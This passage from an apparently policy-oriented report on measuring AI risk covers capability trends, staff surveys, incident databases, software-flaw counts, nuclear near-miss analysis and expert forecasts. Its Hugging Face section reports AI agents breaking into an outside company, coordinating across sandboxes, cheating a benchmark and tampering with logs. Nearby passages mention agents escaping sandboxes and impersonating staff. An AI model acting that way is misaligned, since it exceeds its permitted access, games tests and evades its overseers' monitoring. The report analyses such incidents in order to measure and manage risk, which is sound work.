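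The measured rate of progress depends just as much on how capability is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the length of the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, but the units of that score still depend on the S-shaped curve the analyst chose.

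Critics suspect that part of the measured acceleration in 2024 came from the choice of tests. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models did best. If the critics are right, Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, which both grew faster, would corroborate each other less than they seem to.

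Many decisions do not require a scale of capability. Hours of human work are a unit that exists independently of the tests. An official who wants to know when AI will be able to do a hacking task that takes a person a week can make a forecast in hours and later check it, without deciding how much "better" that makes the model. Comparisons in calendar time require even less. To say that open-weight models are six months behind, one only has to know which models are equally good and when they came out.

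Forecasts of this kind also tolerate large errors in the measured level of capability. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that its prediction for the coming decade would hold even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which moves a forecast by 12 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one. That shift is far too large for a decision about next spring, but it matters less to a government planning for 2035.

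Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their work gives it some further support. When they plotted their models' abilities without converting them into minutes, the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons after rescaling (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track something stable across its tasks, even if minutes are an imperfect unit for it.

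The critics are right that statements such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" or "progress has doubled in speed" have no definite meaning unless the speaker names the measure. But they have not shown that a trend in task length is useless for predicting task length. Extrapolating is still uncertain, because Moss found that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. An official can guard against this by keeping two or three trend lines and dropping those that new results contradict.

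### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so surveys of users can mislead even though they ask about real work rather than artificial tests. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

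The result does not show that AI slows programmers down today, because the tools have changed a lot since early 2025. METR's later estimates suggested a speed-up of up to about 20%, with serious caveats. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* did not use METR's follow-up study of 57 developers because, by METR's own account, the developers had chosen which tasks to submit and had reported their time unreliably. If they withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, the study would have underestimated how much AI helps. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

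The mistaken beliefs in the first trial matter more for monitoring, because companies use similar beliefs as evidence about risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

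Small samples are a particular problem when the worrying answer is rare. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all of them say no. Up to 14% of the company's researchers could still think otherwise (at 95% confidence), and they might be the ones who have used the model most.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's original report had been its only evidence. Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion from inadequate evidence, and the same method could produce false reassurance about a stronger model.

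High estimates from staff need the same caution. In autumn 2026, Anthropic employees informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra's rough calculation from capability trends gives some support, at about ten times, but Cotra called it very uncertain. Staff can also be right about the time AI saves on a task and wrong about the task's value. If AI takes an hour to do an analysis that would have taken a person 12, but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, the research has not moved 12 times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects its own counts of code and experiments to grow faster than overall progress (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

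A company can improve its surveys with little effort by asking more people, offering more finely graded answer choices and reporting who did not respond. It can also compare the answers with measurements on a small sample of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one possible source of these measurements. Transcripts show what the agent did and when, so nobody has to remember it, but an analyst still has to estimate how long a person would have taken. A randomized trial on even a few dozen tasks a year would help check that estimate, and the company would lose only the time AI would have saved on the tasks done without it.

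## Counting incidents and near misses

Records of real incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. In early 2026 an apparently AI-generated picture misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, who were looking for an escaped wolf. Scammers also used AI images of missing dogs to ask the dogs' owners in Florida for vet's fees. Atherton (2026) lists both cases in *AI Incident Roundup*, a periodic summary of new entries in a public database.

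Records of incidents and near misses avoid some of the problems of testing because they show what people and AI systems did outside the laboratory. But an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. The number of reports can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to danger.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, covers harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and the material comes largely from the press. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached incident 1828. The amount of harm varies greatly between incidents: individual missing dogs each have their own number, and so does a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

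The database has been growing faster. According to Atherton, it added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. From August to mid-November it added another 210, or about 60 a month, compared with 36 a month in the winter. Atherton warns against treating these figures as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 summer entries concern Kosovo, because faked videos around an election there prompted Atherton to search local coverage for older cases. Without those 15, the summer batch would be 23% larger than the winter one instead of 37%.

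The summer batch also includes an earthquake warning that failed in February 2023. Counting incidents by the year they happened dates such cases correctly, but editors are still adding cases from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out, so the latest year's count will usually look too low at first.

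The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as large. It uses software to gather and sort news stories automatically. By November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in the OECD's September figures, an increase of roughly 23 a day. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. Of 16 entries dated 9 or 10 November, six were hazards, including a forecast that Germany might lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. A total that includes forecasts and lobbying will rise when people talk more about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

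A third project, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by severity, cause and type of risk. To check the method, two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts differ that much, an apparent rise in severe incidents may come from how they were rated.

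Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications, but only after the researchers improved its instructions using the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study and will reclassify the whole database with the new method. This is better than applying the method only to new incidents, because counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

| Collection | Source | What it includes | Latest total |
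|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly press reports, with public submissions | Harms and near harms from AI in use | Incident number 1828 (mid-November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News stories sorted by software | Harms, and hazards that could lead to harm | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports | The same incidents, classified by language models | No separate total |

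All three depend heavily on journalists, so a rise in all of them is much weaker confirmation than a matching rise in sources such as hospital records or insurance claims.

### Correcting for detection and use

An analyst can separate the causes of a rise with a simple formula:

reports = number of uses × events per use × share of events reported

Wider use increases the first term. Press coverage and better detection increase the last. Only the middle term measures the danger of each use.

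Suppose reports of AI-assisted fraud triple from 300 a year to 900, while banks get better at recognising such fraud and the share reported doubles from 10% to 20%. The true number of frauds then rises by half, from 3,000 to 4,500. If use of the AI tools also doubles, from 10 million occasions to 20 million, the rate falls by a quarter, from 300 frauds per million uses to 225, even though the press would report a tripling.

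The total still matters because police have to investigate 4,500 frauds instead of 3,000, and growth in the tools' use does not reduce the harm to each victim. The rate is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the tools are getting safer.

The weak point is the share of frauds that gets reported, which nobody observes directly. If that share had risen 1.5 times in this example, the true number of frauds would have doubled, and if it had tripled, the true number would not have changed. The estimate should therefore be given as a range, from no change to a doubling.

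A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by staging some and seeing how many its checks catch. If the checks catch 30 of 50 staged incidents, or 60%, then 12 detected real incidents suggest a total of about 20, provided that the staged ones are no easier to spot.

An official can also estimate the total number of cases by comparing two lists. Suppose the police know of 100 cases and the banks of 80, with 20 on both lists. The banks found a fifth of the cases known to the police, so their 80 cases are probably about a fifth of a total of 400. This method works only if the lists are independent. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would give too low a total, because a case that makes headlines is likely to appear in both.

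New reporting laws also change the share of incidents that get reported. In November, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports, according to an entry in the OECD monitor. When the requirement starts, reports should rise even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Officials could measure the effect by continuing the old voluntary count alongside the new one for a year.

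### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security is a real case with much better data. Researchers register each publicly known software flaw under its own number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws that year by 13 November 2026. A separate count came to 97,664, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025.

VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Many were in old code, where attackers could already have found them, so much of the rise in recorded flaws reflects better detection. Researchers at Cisco Talos expect the rise to level off once AI has searched that code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Another reason for the rise, according to Zero Day Clock,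 a public scoreboard of software flaws, is that more organisations can now register flaws.

Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws. The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). VulnCheck's figure was still about 1.4% in November. Anyone who measured danger by the number of recorded flaws would have overestimated how much the danger grew.

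But a steady share of a growing total is a growing number. VulnCheck's November figure of 1.4% represented 1,363 exploited flaws. The company had found 884 in all of 2025, as Garrity (2026) reported in *State of Exploitation 2026*. Other organisations also found an increase, though they disagree about its size:

| Source | Comparison | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, for VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
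| Hinton, citing Cisco Talos | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Cornelißen, citing VulnCheck | 2026 to 13 November with all of 2025 | More than doubled | Up 54% |

VulnCheck's figures are hard to reconcile. It counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. Reaching 1,363 by mid-November would have required more than 190 a month after June. Either attackers became much more active, or the two figures measure different things.

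Google's analysts use a narrower count and are more worried. They found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month (Greig 2026, *Google*). They think attackers may be using AI to work out which flaws a software update fixes and attack customers who have not yet installed it.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. The share for 2026 will therefore probably rise as evidence comes in. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days. The count was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of flaws exploited this early had not risen with the total number of flaws up to June.

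Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall share. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers could still be somewhat more or less likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others.

Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because new registration rules affect only the number recorded. That is too strict if the purpose is to show that the raw total is misleading. But an official deciding how much to spend on defence should use the number of exploited flaws, because the share of recorded flaws that are exploited can fall while attacks increase.

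### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they did so on their own initiative, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in was a security incident, and it was also a near miss because agents able to do this could have done far more damage with a different aim.

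OpenAI published its findings on 26 August but left some matters undisclosed, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher published their own report the same day, after spending a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

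About 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Each ran in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it, but they communicated through an unauthorised shared message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the entire benchmark. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

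This is strong evidence that separate sandboxes do not reliably keep agents apart, and that agents can sustain a joint effort their developer never wanted. The investigators saw the evidence firsthand, and they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. That makes the report easier to rely on than METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

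The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many agents OpenAI ran in similar conditions without trouble. OpenAI also chose the dates that counted as part of the incident, and three people cannot examine everything 1,200 agents did in a week. The agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking may have been a more obvious way to cheat than it would be for an agent doing somebody's accounts.

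METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, including what motivated the agents. In late October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. Epoch AI published a report about the incident, which the public might otherwise never have learned of, and it became incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database.

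### How the nuclear regulator uses near misses

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for a yearly count to be very useful, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also studies events that could have led to one. Two events in the late 1970s gave it reason to start. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there did not know about the earlier event, and part of the core melted.

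The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. It works in three steps:

1. Plant operators have to report certain failures, and the commission's staff pick out those that could form part of a path to core damage.
2. Analysts take a model of the plant that shows which safety systems would have to fail before the core was damaged, and how likely each failure is.
3. They mark the equipment that failed in the real event as failed, leave the rest at its usual failure probability, and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed.

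Suppose a plant loses its outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. The other generator fails to start one time in 50. If it fails, staff have a one-in-ten chance of failing to restore power before the core is damaged. The conditional probability of core damage is therefore 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500. With both generators available, and failing independently, it would have been one in 25,000.

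The method also covers weaknesses that no emergency exposed. If the generator had been broken for 30 days and the plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average, the chance of an outage during those 30 days was about 0.4%. Multiplying that by the extra risk from having one generator instead of two gives roughly eight chances in a million of core damage.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor if it estimates that the event carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No accident followed, so a count of accidents would have missed the event, but the commission estimated that it added about six in a thousand to the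 probability of core damage.

### Whether the method works for AI

Nobody can yet do this calculation for an AI catastrophe with useful precision. Nuclear analysts have one clearly defined outcome, core damage, whereas a break-in by AI agents could lead to many kinds of serious harm. Reactor parts also stay in service for decades, which gives analysts time to learn how often they fail, but AI companies replace their models within months.

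Suppose the Hugging Face break-in would have become a disaster only if three more things had gone wrong: the agents had pursued something more harmful than test answers, OpenAI had failed to stop them in time, and the victims had failed to limit the damage. If analysts can say only that each had a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of disaster lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. By the nuclear commission's standards, the event could be anything from a borderline precursor to a significant one.

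Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Nuclear analysts adjust for shared causes, such as a flood that disables both generators. The problem is worse with AI, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses and can pass discoveries to each other, as they did in July. Unlike faulty equipment, AI agents can also try to hide a failure, and these agents tried to tamper with logs.

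The method is more promising for a narrower outcome that companies can test, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer. Suppose staged tests show that a company's sandbox stops 95% of attempts and its monitoring stops 80% of the rest. An attempt then has a 1% chance of success. If an incident reveals a hole that lets any agent out of the sandbox, only the monitoring can stop an attempt, and the chance of success rises to 20%. If ten agents use the hole and the monitoring has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The company should treat the hole as an emergency even if its monitoring caught the first agent.

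A government could ask companies to confidentially report this figure for each near miss, along with the number of attempts and the total number of agent runs. That would give it the denominator missing from the July investigation and let it tell whether attempts were becoming more common or companies were simply running more agents.

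## Setting a first estimate of probability and of harm

A government deciding how much to spend on precautions needs someone to turn trends in capability and counts of incidents into a probability and an amount of harm. The first estimate can be rough, but it has to be definite enough that other people can later say whether new evidence should raise or lower it.

### Writing the question

A usable forecast specifies an event, a threshold of harm, a period, and a way to tell whether the event happened. The statement "AI may enable a serious attack on a hospital" specifies only the event. An official could instead ask whether a cyberattack will cost a large British hospital at least £50 million during 2027, with the hospital's published accounts showing the loss and the police confirming that the attackers used AI.

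Thresholds need the most care, because people use the same word for very different amounts of harm. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophe can begin at just over 50 deaths. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) survey of experts, the top grade of severity starts at a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, counts an event as a global catastrophe if more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, dies within five years. Two experts who agreed about everything else could put the chance of an "AI catastrophe" at 60% and 1% because they had different thresholds in mind.

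A threshold can also be so low that the event has already happened, which makes a forecast of it useless for planning. One participant in the MIT survey complained that AI had already caused more than $1 million of damage, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, their lost income alone would be $10 million.

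Forecasts for different periods have to be converted before anyone compares them. If the risk is constant, a probability p over n years corresponds to a yearly probability of:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 20% chance over five years is therefore about 4.4% a year.

The rule for deciding whether an event happened can matter as much as the event itself. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. An official concerned with access to models in general would have wanted a broader question.

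People can also misread what a question measured. The institute once asked forecasters what share of its panel would, in December 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. It first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But someone certain that progress would be moderate might still have answered 60% for that scenario, expecting the other 40% of the panel to choose another. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

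### Four sources of a starting probability

If similar events have happened often, an official can start from their frequency. A simple formula for k events in n years puts the chance for the next year at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which avoids an estimate of zero for something that has not happened yet. Past frequencies rest on real events and are hard to dispute, but someone has to choose which part of the past is similar enough to count. For an event that has never happened, an official who counts the four years since chatbots became popular gets 17%, and one who counts 14 years of modern machine learning gets 6%. Frequencies also go out of date when attackers get better tools.

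Experts can take new tools into account, and a structured procedure reduces the influence of whoever speaks loudest. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The method is good for ranking a long list of risks when there is little data on them. The MIT survey used it in late 2025, with 272 experts and three anonymous rounds covering risks over the next five years (MIT Sloan describes the procedure). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that many of the risks could have catastrophic outcomes.

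Expert judgement is less reliable for small probabilities. In an earlier survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was either 5% or one in 15 million, depending on the wording of the question. Experts know more than the public, but few have practice in telling a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to join a study of its dangers.

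A forecasting panel repeatedly asks the same people what will happen by given dates. The organisers can later score the answers to see who predicts well, and can track when opinion changes. They can soon score answers about next year, but scores for answers about 2100 will come far too late to be useful. AI can also advance faster than a panel expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on one panel expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed.

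An analyst can estimate the probability of something that has never happened by breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as nuclear analysts do. A defender can then see which step to work on, and a critic can challenge one step without rejecting the rest. However, the uncertainty in each step compounds, and the steps may not be independent, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The estimate will be too low if the analyst overlooks another route to the same harm.

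An official should use at least two of these sources, because they fail in different ways. A wide gap between a past frequency and an expert estimate is worth investigating before the official averages the two. The experts may know about a change that the record does not yet reflect, or they may not have looked at the record.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest regular source of such forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The institute sends out a new set of questions roughly every month and collects written reasons along with numerical forecasts. It compares the answers of experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who predicted unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

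The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. Think-tank researchers were the largest group of experts, so the median expert forecast is not the median forecast of AI scientists.

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. The institute asked many of the questions twice, once for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030 and once for a world of rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median experts' answers:

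| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The difference in catastrophic risk is roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, as the institute summarises it, but more than twelvefold for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

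These are conditional forecasts, so an official who wants one overall figure must also estimate how likely each scenario is. Suppose the official gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, ignoring anything in between. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. If later evidence leads the official to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the overall figure rises to 3.4%, even though neither conditional forecast has changed.

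Forecasters thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

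Both groups also said that if the event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant risk of 3.9% a year would give the same 62% by 2050, with 20% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The experts therefore expected a fairly steady yearly risk that starts a little below 3.9%.

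An official who compares only group medians will miss both the disagreement within each group and each member's own uncertainty. In 2025, before AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics), the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

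Past losses offer a check on the cybercrime forecasts. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. That is above the median forecast even for rapid AI progress, which implies growth of 22% a year. The experts may have good reason to expect a slowdown, since three years is a short record and better reporting may explain part of the rise. But an official who planned for $46 billion would be assuming that growth falls by almost half.

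### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. For probabilities p₁ and p₂ the method takes the geometric mean of the two odds, o, and turns it back into a probability:

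o = √[p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂)]

combined probability = o/(1 + o)

The odds here are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 95, which is a probability of 1.04%, a fifth of the ordinary average. (An ordinary average of the odds would give 5.3%, so it matters which mean an analyst uses.)

The choice of average can change a policy decision. If a precaution is worth its cost only when the yearly probability is above 2%, it is worth buying under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean of the odds.

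Real disagreements can be just as wide. The Forecasting Research Institute had people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure represents experts in general, because the organisers recruited the concerned group partly through the project's funder.

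The ordinary average suits a case in which one of two schools of thought is right and the official cannot tell which. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the overall risk is about 5%. The geometric mean suits forecasters who are making noisy guesses about the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But it is very sensitive to extreme confidence. If the sceptical expert had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1% to 0.03%, while the ordinary average would have barely changed.

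LEAP reports medians, which one extreme answer cannot distort, but a median does not reflect how high a minority's estimates are. If 60 of 100 experts say 1% and the other 40 say 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 12.6%. For a decision about money, an official should usually start with the mean, because expected losses depend on it, and then check whether there are good reasons for the highest estimates. The individual estimates should stay on file, since nobody can recover them from the combined figure.

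### The scales in Britain's National Risk Register

Governments that compare many dangers often rate both probability and harm from one to five. Britain published its latest public list, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, from floods to attacks on infrastructure. For each one, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

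The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands and the names of the impact levels. The figures for deaths and cost below are examples from the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
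| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials score likelihood and impact separately. They give a pandemic, for instance, four for likelihood and five for impact. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services and damage to security, so an event can score highly without killing many people.

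The likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because attackers' plans change faster. The same score can therefore represent different yearly risks. A 10% chance over two years is about 5.1% a year, and a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year.

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it separately instead of giving it its own position on the register's grid. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. According to the 2025 register, probability and impact scores work less well for these risks because they are systemic and enduring. AI still affects the scored risks indirectly, because the departments responsible for each one have to show how chronic risks could make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks,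 which AI can speed up and enable less skilled attackers to carry out.

The science and technology department also keeps an AI risk register that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in a February parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the register covers the full range of AI risks to the country.

Treating AI this way is reasonable because much of its effect will come through hacking, fraud or disease, and a separate entry would count the same harm twice. But the public cannot see how much of any score is due to AI. And if the likelihood of a cyberattack rose from 6% to 24%, its score would still be four. To notice such changes, a government should record the percentage behind each score and how much of it officials attribute to AI.

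The top of the impact scale is also open-ended. An event that killed 1,100 people would score five, the same as one that killed a million. This matters little when planning emergency services, which would be fully stretched either way, but it makes the scale unsuitable for calculating an average loss.

### Loss curves and extreme losses

A loss curve shows, for each size of loss, the chance that the actual loss will be at least that large. It covers the whole range of possible losses, while a worst-case scenario describes only one point in that range. The curve falls from left to right because the chance of losing at least a given amount shrinks as the amount grows.

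Suppose a country faces four possible sizes of AI-assisted cyberattack, with at most one attack a year:

| Loss | Chance of this loss in a year | Chance of at least this loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 10% | 12.55% | £1 million |
| £100 million | 2% | 2.55% | £2 million |
| £1 billion | 0.5% | 0.55% | £5 million |
| £20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | £10 million |

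The average loss is £18 million a year, and more than half of it comes from an attack that has a one in 2,000 chance of happening each year. The chance that no such attack happens in a given decade is 99.5%. An analyst who relied on ten years of records would therefore almost certainly leave the attack out, and would probably estimate the average loss at about £8 million a year or less.

For many kinds of loss, large events become rarer in a regular way that statisticians call a power law:

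chance of a loss above x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss in the data, and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The largest 1% of events account for about 7% of all losses if α is 2.4, and about 46% if α is 1.2. If α is one or less, the distribution's average is infinite, and the average of the observed losses tends to keep growing as more years of data come in.

The LEAP forecast of cybercrime supplies two points on such a curve. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts put the median loss for 2031 at $70 billion and gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. These points give little information about worse years. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fits both points and implies a 1% chance of losing more than about $186 billion. A power law also fits both, but implies a 1% chance of losing more than about $348 billion. Both figures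 come from the choice of curve rather than from forecasters, so an official planning for extreme losses should ask forecasters about such losses directly.

### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

The most detailed public attempt to put such numbers on AI-assisted hacking comes from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. Each model multiplies four factors:

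expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine models covers criminals who lock small companies' computers and demand a ransom. The steps below follow that model's structure but use invented figures to keep the arithmetic short.

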